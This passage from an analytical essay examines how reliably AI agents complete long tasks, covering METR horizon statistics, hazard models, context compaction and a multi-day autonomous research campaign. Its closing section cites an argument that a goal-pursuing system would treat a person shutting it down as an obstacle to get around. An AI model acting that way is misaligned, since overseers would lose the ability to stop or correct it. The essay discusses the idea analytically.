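The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. Ord could check this against only one pair of figures, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later pairs fit the prediction much worse.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
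|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The correction for Opus 4.6 reflects a March 2026 fix to METR's software, which had been penalising steep curves and so made every curve a little too shallow and every ratio a little too low. The pairs for the two older models predate the fix, so their true ratios are probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

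A ratio of 0.10 is still far below 0.32, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so the ratio depends only on the slope β, and anything that flattens the curve lowers the ratio. METR (2026) examined two possible causes of flattening in a research note on its modelling assumptions. First, agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. If the data are changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon falls to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rises to over 2 hours, which makes the ratio at least 0.22. Second, the human times are noisy. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of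 four. A rough correction for this noise gives horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Neither change alone raises the ratio to 0.32.

Ord soon gave up the constant hazard for a different reason. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k that lets the hazard change during a task:

probability of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At that value, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard for agents probably does fall during a task.

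The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard predicts 99% success on tasks of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts that success rate only on tasks of under 40 seconds. Current data can't show which curve is right at high reliability, since METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 very diverse tasks for each range of task lengths.

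### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling curve like this, just as the mixture of agents with and without a lead did in the Markov chain. The curve therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average chance of failure is 5.5% at the first step but about 1.1% after 50 steps, because nearly all the runs still going are on easy tasks.

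Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data on repeated runs show that a model's success rate does differ greatly between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third, with mixed results on the rest. If 2 hours 17 minutes were its half-life on all tasks, its chance of success would range from 63% on the shortest of these to 40% on the longest. It would pass all six runs on at most 6% or 7% of tasks and fail all six on at most 5%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If runs were independent and success depended only on the task's length, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

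A single hazard for all tasks is wrong, at least for METR's collection. A constant hazard within each task is still possible, but the rate would have to differ greatly between tasks. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on one two-hour task and 1% of the time on another would need a half-life of about 138 hours on the first and 18 minutes on the second. An agent model with a separate half-life for each task can fit nearly any result, but it predicts little about a task nobody has tried. When an agent fails all six attempts at a task, it is also more plausible that it can't do some necessary part of the task than that it was unlucky six times.

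Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could exactly reproduce any logistic curve of METR's type with a ratio of one quarter or less. Every measured pair in the table meets this condition. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazards rise as the agent works. Hamilton's values of k therefore can't establish that hazards fall within tasks, however much data of the same kind METR collects.

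### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same tasks can be used to predict success on longer ones. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, an agent's chance of succeeding once is e^(−λt), and its chance of succeeding in both of two separate runs is e^(−2λt). That is also its chance of succeeding once on a task that is twice as long and has the same hazard. The two chances remain equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at both lengths.

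In the earlier example, two runs of a 50-step task both succeed 37% of the time if the task is easy and almost never if it is hard, for an average of 18%. One run of a 100-step task also succeeds 18% of the time on average, so two runs are equivalent to one run on a task longer by a factor of 2. The factor would be more than 2 if the hazard fell during a task and less than 2 if it rose. In the extreme case where an agent always or never solves each task, a second run adds no risk and the factor is 1.

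Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the median factor was about 1.4 in the newer data and 1.3 in the older data. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older data, the intervals for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes lay entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas constant hazards would make it 4 times shorter.

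Taken at face value, these results suggest that hazards rise during a task, as they would if each mistake made further mistakes more likely. The newer data are less clear, because only three of the five models that allow a comparison between separate batches have intervals entirely below 2, and none of the ten models does if the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The calculation also assumes that long tasks are not a harder mix than short ones, and that runs of the same task are independent. If a shared fault in the testing system tends to make runs fail together, the calculated factor will be too low.

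A factor below 2 could also mean that the agent's hazard is constant but difficulty grows faster than human time, so that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard as a two-hour one. This is possible because METR's two-hour tasks are separate tasks, not halves of its four-hour tasks. Zhao concludes that no statistical method can distinguish between these explanations using METR's data, because that would require the same task at several lengths.

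### Human minutes and difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian give a more direct reason to doubt that human minutes are the right unit. They estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from which of 26 AI models solved it, then compared difficulty with human time. METR's method assumes a straight line, in which each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead, and it was nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes but close to straight elsewhere.

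A constant hazard per human minute can't produce this flat stretch. A 30-minute task has 15 times as many minutes as a 2-minute task, so a model that solves 60% of 2-minute tasks would solve 0.6¹⁵ of the 30-minute ones, or about 1 in 2,000. The fitted curve predicts that it would do nearly as well on both. The bent line also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight one on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, though the improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

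The result also implies that a rise in METR's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of the models' underlying ability, which don't use the conversion to human time, follow almost the same path as METR's original plot. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line may bend again for tasks longer than those in the current set.

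Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be an even worse guide to whether a model will succeed. METR's note on limitations reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer work than for software and research tasks. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid software jobs, although the price ought to reflect how long an engineer would need.

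How long a job would take a person therefore helps predict whether an agent will succeed, but mainly because longer jobs tend to contain harder parts. In the step-by-step model, by contrast, long tasks are hard even if every part is easy.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the step-by-step mechanism on its own, using a task with easy steps that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

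All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, far higher than its error rate on the first turn. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so a model's first-turn accuracy didn't predict its reliability over the whole task.

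To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so some of the decline came from the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost entirely overcame the effect of length over 100 turns, but their own earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

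Self-conditioning can't explain an agent's first mistake, because the record contains no mistakes before then. In a model where every mistake is fatal, it can't affect the outcome either, because the first mistake already decides it. It matters in work where an agent can make a mistake and still succeed, such as most software repair, because it makes the hazard depend on the agent's history. A modeller can account for this by adding the number of mistakes in the record to the state. The step-by-step description then still works, but reliability per step is no longer constant.

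Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may train these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text, and the models reason about each turn without referring to their earlier answers. In other models, deleting the history reduced self-conditioning, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully remove it.

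Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models like DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once. In a similar test, the longest lists that reasoning models could add with at least 80% accuracy were 120 numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's errors were independent, this would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, small slips of this kind couldn't account for many of its failures on METR's two-hour tasks, unless each task involves thousands of steps. Real steps are harder than adding two-digit numbers, though. Sinha and colleagues found signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including web shopping and household tasks, but they tested models from 2025 and point out that further training could change these results.

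### Which failures grow with length

A constant hazard also implies that each cause's share of failures stays the same as tasks get longer. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.8% chance of misreading its instructions and a 0.2% chance of making a bad plan. Bad plans will then cause a fifth of failures on both short and long tasks, even though long tasks fail more often.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found that the proportions change. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. Buying headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if an agent takes 50 actions to do it. They lengthened tasks by inserting further necessary steps or by joining several tasks together.

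They sorted failures into seven kinds, such as misunderstanding an instruction, making a false assumption, or carrying an earlier mistake forward. As tasks got longer, planning and memory failures came to dominate. In a planning failure, an agent might delete a database backup before the new copy is complete. Each command is correct on its own but the order is wrong, so an error rate measured one step at a time would miss the mistake.

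Performance could also fall much faster than it would with a constant error rate. Wang and colleagues describe simulated robots that reliably move a single block but fail completely when a task takes three steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time should complete three steps 86% of the time.

This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against a single error rate. The steps added to make a task longer may be of a harder kind, which would change the proportions even if each kind of step had a constant error rate. A language model assigned most of the labels. Its agreement with human experts on a sample of 40 runs was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.61. A run can also have several kinds of failure, so its label doesn't always identify what went wrong first.

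### Repairing mistakes

Recovering from mistakes makes long tasks easier than the constant-hazard model suggests, whereas all the effects so far, apart from the disputed fall in the hazard, make them harder. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting harm. Its half-life rises from 69 steps to 693, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%.

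How much an agent can repair depends on the task as well as the agent. When the calendar bug-fixer breaks something, a test usually fails, and the agent can undo the edit. In the running-total experiment, the model gets no feedback, and Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed from its first wrong total. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out self-correction. Their figures may therefore underestimate how well agents do on work with good tests, but be about right for work where mistakes are invisible or permanent, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

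People may be better at recovering from mistakes than agents have been. In METR's original data, the human success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay says 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, but his own rule is to square it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he also pointed out that the data combine people of different abilities, which would slow the decline just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

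Success rates alone can't show how many of its mistakes an agent repairs. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and never repairs any has the same half-life as one that makes a mistake on one step in 100 and repairs 90% of them. Removing the tests that reveal mistakes would not affect the first agent, but it might reduce the second agent's half-life to 69 steps.

An evaluator has to intervene during the task to tell them apart. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several lengths, and introducing errors along the way. For example, the evaluator could break a line of code the bug-fixer already repaired, then record whether it notices, how many steps it needs to fix the damage, and whether its other work gets worse in the meantime.

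## What changes when the work outlasts the agent's memory?

Suppose the evaluator breaks a line that the bug-fixer repaired three hours earlier. If the bug-fixer still has its complete record, it can compare the line with its own edit and see the damage. If the harness has compacted the record, the bug-fixer has only a summary, which it wrote before it had any reason to think the line would matter again.

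The standard models leave out memory limits. AIXI remembers its whole history, and an ideal POMDP agent keeps an exact belief, which preserves everything relevant from its history. Both also choose their next action instantly. Theories of bounded agency drop these assumptions in different ways, so they make different predictions about what a limited agent will do.

### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, he wanted to replace economists' perfectly rational person, who knows every option and foresees every consequence, with behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent sets a standard in advance, looks for options and takes the first one that meets it.

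Suppose the bug-fixer could find three repairs, worth 6, 7 and 9 to its users, and its standard is 7. It will choose the repair worth 7 if it finds that one before the one worth 9, whereas an unbounded agent will choose the one worth 9 regardless of the order. Satisficing therefore predicts that changing the order of the search results can change which repair the agent chooses, and that a higher standard will make the search longer.

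The unbounded model also assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, under this assumption, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Similarly, a bug-fixing agent that has read the entire program would learn nothing by thinking about it, because the code determines what the program does.

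In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes some real decision-makers. They object that it never became a general theory of how to build a limited agent. Researchers could calculate the best standard for certain problems, but they held the rest of the agent's design fixed.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian look for the best program instead of the best action. For a set of environments E, they define perfect rationality and bounded optimality like this:

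f* = arg max over all f of V(f, E)

l* = arg max over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

In the first line, f is any function from what the agent has perceived to what it does next, and V is its average utility. In the second, M is a machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and V is the average utility of running program l on M. Thinking time affects this utility because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

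For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory (2²⁶ bits) can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. None can play perfect chess under tournament rules, because the clock would run out first. But at least one must have the best average result against a given group of opponents, and any program that does is bounded-optimal.

In a smaller example, three procedures for choosing an action take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the first 10 seconds, and the agent earns nothing if no procedure has finished by then. Running only the 7-second procedure earns 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, while the 5-second one earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent should prefer the procedure with the lower reward. On a machine twice as fast, the averages are 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the order reverses. The task is the same in both cases, so a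 model that describes only the task can't predict the change.

Limited memory can change the best behaviour too. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players without memory limits play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman showing that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players' programs have few enough internal states.

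For a language-model agent, the context window is part of the machine M. The best program for a large window might keep whole test logs, while the best program for a small one has to take notes. Bounded optimality predicts this difference but not what the notes will contain, because nobody knows the best program for such a machine, and training may not have produced it.

### Plans that save deliberation

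A limited agent can also save computation by not reconsidering its decisions. The interruption theorem for options supports constant reconsideration only when comparing the alternatives takes no time or computation. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) instead assumes that thinking takes time and that the world may change in the meantime.

In their account, adopting a plan commits the agent to it. Someone who plans to attend a meeting no longer has to keep weighing whether to go. She works out how to get there, rules out anything that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Plans can also be partial, because detailed plans for the distant future are often useless. She may plan to buy a book and decide later how to pay for it.

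A filter checks each new option against the agent's existing plans, and compatible options go on to full deliberation. An override lets through certain incompatible options, such as those that would avoid serious trouble. Suppose the bug-fixer has decided to repair the time-zone function, then finds a newer date library that would make the repair unnecessary. If this doesn't trigger the override, the agent continues the repair, even if switching to the library would be better and an unbounded agent would therefore switch.

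Ignoring the library may be a mistake in this case and still be the result of a good design. A more sensitive override would catch more opportunities like this one, but the agent would also spend more time reconsidering plans it ends up keeping.

The planning account differs from both versions of the options model. An agent that always runs its options to the end ignores every surprise, and one that interrupts them freely switches whenever something better appears. A bug-fixer that reacts to a nearly full disk but ignores the library fits the planning account best.

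Written plans become more important once the work outlasts the context window, because they preserve decisions after the agent has lost the record of making them. But if a summary keeps the plan and drops the reasons for it, the agent may not notice when those reasons stop being true.

### Agents inside their own environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object to the clean separation between agent and environment in models like AIXI. They describe two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. AIXI is a good model of him. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change, so she has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

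The bug-fixer is more like Emmy, because its notes are files on the computer it is repairing. A script that deletes old files could delete part of its memory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on AIXI, points out that AIXI treats its policy as something no event in the environment can overwrite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem, which is that AIXI can't represent a world that contains another AIXI. It can consider only environments that a computer could at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself isn't in that class.

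Emmy's size is probably her most important property for long tasks. Bayesian learning starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules them out one by one, but Emmy can't store a complete description of even one. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if the true world isn't in the collection, an agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever. A bug-fixing agent may keep switching between blaming the time-zone function and blaming the database if those are the only causes it considers and the real fault lies in how two phones save changes at the same moment.

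*Embedded Agency* argues that an agent that doesn't learn in the Bayesian way may work against its own earlier actions. An ideal Bayesian agent with a fixed goal avoids this. The paper is a survey of unsolved problems, so it gives reasons to expect such conflicts but doesn't estimate how common they are.

### A world too big to learn once

The reinforcement-learning researchers Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises it as the view that the world will always be too large and complex for an agent to simulate fully. On this view, the agent must keep deciding what knowledge to keep and what to forget. The paper contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. If that hypothesis is right, training on enough simulated tasks might teach an agent how the real world works, so that it could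 act there without further learning.

The big world hypothesis predicts that an agent that stops learning will do worse than one that keeps adapting, even if the rules of the world never change. In the unbounded model, an agent that has found the optimal policy gains nothing from further learning.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical version in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They represent the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, much as a pattern of cells can compute inside Conway's Game of Life. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state always limits it, and that the agent does worse if it stops learning. But they measure success by "interactivity", which in their experiments is the reduction in prediction error from continued learning. An agent that has stopped learning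 can hardly score well on that measure, so the result is weak evidence about agents with ordinary tasks.

### What a summary has to keep

Language-model agents run into these limits when their context fills up. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes three kinds of compaction. Masking drops parts of the context according to a fixed rule, such as clearing old tool results. Summarisation rewrites the context in fewer words and is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the newest kind, developers train a model specifically to compress its context.

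*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The language model writes the summary itself, and the next compaction summarises that summary and whatever has happened since. Agents often keep the full log on disk, but summarising it afresh for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

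An agent sees a record and writes a summary of at most B bits. A question arrives afterwards, and the agent has to answer it from the summary alone. The problem is to find how large B must be. Computer scientists already study an equivalent problem, in which Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message. The minimum length of a message that lets Bob answer is the problem's one-way communication complexity.

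Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest adequate summary, for a given set of questions and error rate, has exactly this length. Their proof shows that any method of writing and reading summaries is also a method for Alice and Bob to communicate with the same errors, and vice versa. Known results about communication therefore apply directly to compaction.

For example, suppose an agent has listed the packages a program depends on, and a user later asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with security flaws. Since the security list could name any package, the summary has to identify the program's packages exactly. For N packages out of U, this takes at least N log₂(U/N) bits. With 500 packages out of about a million, that is roughly 5,500 bits, less than a kilobyte. A summary has plenty of room for this, so the harder problem for the agent is knowing in advance that the packages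 will matter.

Rewriting a record can also produce a shorter summary than selecting items from it. Suppose the summary has to show exactly which of 1,024 known items appear in the record. A method that can only copy items may have to copy all 1,024 names at 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits. A method that can write anything needs only one yes-or-no bit per item, or 1,024 bits.

These are minimum lengths, and a real language model may do much worse. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 had 15,000 web addresses in its context. Its compaction instructions explained that every later question would be whether a particular address was in the set. Its summary of about 1,800 characters described the general kinds of addresses. In three trials, its answers were wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact table of bits designed for such questions,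 would be wrong about a third of the time. With the full list in context, the error rate was 2%, so compaction caused the failure.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) is closer to ordinary work than remembering 15,000 arbitrary addresses, which few jobs require. It uses only search, coding and workspace tasks that an agent had already completed without compaction. After compaction, the best summariser's success rate was 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. Some of the loss may be normal variation between attempts, since the tasks were selected because the original run succeeded. Within each kind of task, the length of the record was almost uncorrelated with success.

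Some summaries in *CompAct-Bench* treated a question as settled too early, or treated a possibility as open after the agent had ruled it out. Such a summary may keep a fact but change how settled it is. In the search for the vanishing appointments, "storage looks fine so far" became "storage checked, no fault found".

The theorem covers only a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem, although a later summary can't restore what an earlier one discarded. The theorem also assumes that nobody chooses the question after seeing the summary, but an agent chooses its next questions based on its summary. The agent in the example didn't check the storage system because its summary contained "no fault found".

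### A ten-day campaign

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, describe a system built at Salesforce on the assumption that the model will forget. They identify four limits that are much shorter than the job:

- the context window of one model call;
- the lifetime of one process or session;
- the interval at which a person checks on the work;
- the time between failures of any component the agent depends on.

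On a short task, a person can step in when the agent reaches one of these limits, for example by restarting a crashed program. If the agent works alone for days, the harness has to do this instead.

The system has seven levels arranged by timescale, from a tool call that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week. Each level summarises the level below in a file of limited length and occasionally sends instructions down to that level. Worker models and ordinary programs operate at the two lowest levels, a more capable model makes decisions at the middle three, and the human is responsible for the top two. The decision-making model may read at most 40 lines of any log or source file and delegates reading the rest.

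The basic unit of work is a "tick". A clock starts the decision-making model, which reads its saved state from a file, applies preset rules (such as when to stop a failing experiment), decides what to do, acts, and saves the new state to the file. The harness keeps the session open until the model has written this file. After a reset, the model reads the file first, then the human's past decisions, the plan, the open questions and the notes on current experiments.

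Nijkamp and colleagues asked the system to reproduce the published finding that reinforcement learning collapses if the training data come from too old a version of the policy, and that a mathematical correction prevents this. Over ten days, the system woke 211 times, went through 47 context resets and ran about 40 experiments. It used 438 worker sessions and 2,215 of its 3,000 allotted GPU hours. A human checked in once a day, and the system escalated 25 matters. It reproduced the result with both a small and a large model.

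The system's written records changed its later behaviour, although no model's weights changed. After three worker sessions, training still took 958 seconds per step, with no explanation. The decision-making model then wrote six ranked hypotheses and gave a worker new directions every 30 minutes, and the worker reduced the time to 180 seconds.

But written instructions weren't always enough. One worker ended its turn while its job was still running, which could leave expensive machines idle. Every worker's instructions then included a rule against this, but it happened again. The problem stopped only after the harness began blocking workers from ending their turns too early.

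The campaign is good evidence that a system can keep working after its context has filled up many times, but much weaker evidence for this design, because there was only one campaign and no comparison group, such as the same models in a simpler harness. Nijkamp and colleagues were also reporting on their own system. They call it "an existence proof rather than a benchmark". They report that the agent "kept the thread" across every reset, but finishing the task doesn't show that the files preserved everything useful. The human could also have corrected some mistakes when answering the 25 escalations.

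### Which part is the agent?

In the ten-day campaign, the agent could be a single model call, one session, or the model together with its harness and files. Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on where the observer draws the boundary. Their argument applies here, but different boundaries lead to different predictions.

Recent surveys disagree about what counts as part of the agent. Chen and colleagues define the agent as the model plus the method for turning its outputs into actions, and treat the harness as separate. They define an episode as one complete attempt at a task and a session as a continuous period of interaction. By these definitions, the ten-day campaign was one episode spread over many sessions.

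*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness in the agent and divides it into six parts, which handle the model's observations, its context, the control loop, its actions, stored files, and checks on its work.

| What counts as the agent | What it remembers | Prediction after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | Nothing except the text it receives | The same text gives the same probabilities for the next action, whatever happened before |
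| One session | Its current context, including any summary | A new session starts without the old one's knowledge |
| Model, harness and files | Its context and saved files | Work continues if the relevant files survive, even if a different model takes over |

The first prediction is very reliable as long as the model's weights and settings stay the same, but it doesn't help predict which text the model will receive next. Drawing the agent's boundary at the session works for a job that fits into one session, but it fails for the ten-day campaign, where the system kept resuming its work. A modeller can fix this by treating the saved files as observations, but then their contents, which largely determine what happens next, are outside the agent model.

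The widest boundary predicts the continuity that Nijkamp and colleagues observed. It also fits how their system handed work between models. Once stronger workers had found a successful method, routine workers could take over with that method written in their instructions.

Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, let a model decide when to compact its context and which parts to replace, instead of having the harness summarise most of the record when the context was 80% full. With a limit of 32K tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on 90 questions about US government finances rose from 21% to 56%. The benefit shrank with larger limits.

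With the same tools, Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42–53% for the other three models. When the context limit was small, it did worse than with automatic compaction. When warned that its context was nearly full, it usually gave an answer and stopped. Kimi K3's timing depended on its instructions. With a limit of 128K tokens, it typically first compacted when its context was about 84% full if the instructions set a threshold of 85%, and at 29% if they didn't set one.

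An agent model fitted to GPT-6.1 Sol in one harness could therefore predict badly in the other, and the same correction wouldn't work for Opus. Models that managed their own context could also retrieve the original text, which GPT did after 19% of its compactions, so the test doesn't isolate the choice of timing. Devoto and colleagues simulated long tasks by shrinking the context limit, which isn't quite the same as giving an agent weeks of work.

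Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how much long-task ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. If a harness can greatly help one model and hurt another, there may be no fixed shares to measure.

### Does a POMDP with limited memory already cover this?

A defender of the standard models could reply that none of this requires a new theory. A POMDP can include an agent with a finite memory m:

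m′ = u(m, o)

a = π(m′)

Here o is the latest observation, u updates the memory m, and π chooses the action a. Compaction is one of the updates u makes, and a plan is part of m. If m includes the saved files, a context reset erases only part of m. Russell and Subramanian's agent programs already have essentially this form, since they take an observation and an internal state and produce an action and a new internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded agent is equivalent to a policy with internal state acting in a POMDP.

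The reply is right that a POMDP can represent an agent that forgets. But Lewandowski and colleagues' proof requires that anything outside the agent can affect its internal state only through its inputs. A script that deletes the bug-fixer's notes violates this if the notes count as internal memory. The modeller can fix this by treating the notes as part of the environment or the deletion as an input, but must do so before the model applies.

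Prediction is harder. If m can be any text that fits in a window of a million tokens, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 possible memories. That number is finite, but an observer would almost never see the same memory twice, so the model has the same problem as one that uses the entire history as its state.

The modeller could instead assume that the agent makes the best possible use of its limited memory, but this can be badly wrong. In the test with 15,000 web addresses, the theoretical minimum error rate for a summary of the length Opus chose was about 26%, but Opus's actual error rate was slightly over 50%. Bounded optimality might explain the difference if Opus can't run anything like a Bloom filter without tools. But to predict the result in advance, we would need a list of the programs a language model can run, which nobody has.

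A finite-memory model makes a much more useful prediction once the modeller specifies what m contains. If we know m, earlier events should make no further difference to what the agent does. In two runs of the hunt for the vanishing appointments, the agent might have the same summary and files after compaction, but have noticed the slow clock beforehand in only one. The finite-memory model predicts the same behaviour in both from then on, apart from chance. A model that assumes perfect memory predicts that the agent will tend to find the fault sooner in the run where it noticed the clock.

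An evaluator could test this by restarting both runs many times from that point while keeping everything outside the agent the same. If the agent that saw the clock keeps finding the fault sooner, m must be missing something, such as a file the modeller overlooked. The agent's instructions are also part of m, so after several compactions the agent may be working towards its own paraphrase of the goal.

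## Does a longer horizon make a system pursue goals more consistently?

An agent that works towards a paraphrase of its goal can still be easy to predict if it sticks to the paraphrase. The simplest agent model that uses goals assumes that the system has one fixed goal for the whole run and does whatever serves that goal. Longer tasks could make this single-goal model more accurate, because a system that keeps changing its aim will rarely finish them. But a longer run also leaves more room for random errors, distractions and lost instructions, which could make the model less accurate.

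### Wanting as steering around obstacles

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires are more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" only for a pattern of behaviour in which a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. For example, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

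Long tasks require this kind of behaviour because nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong. Suppose the calendar bug-fixer meets 20 obstacles during a job, and each has a 10% chance of diverting it to another goal. It will keep its original goal to the end only 12% of the time. To finish half of such jobs, it must return to that goal after at least 96.6% of obstacles. So if a system often finishes long, unpredictable jobs, we can infer that it usually returns to its goal.

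Soares calls the link between long-horizon ability and goal pursuit almost tautological. It nearly is, because he defines goal pursuit as succeeding despite obstacles and uses the same success as evidence for it. The claim becomes a real prediction when applied to obstacles the system hasn't met. For example, he expects the system to treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

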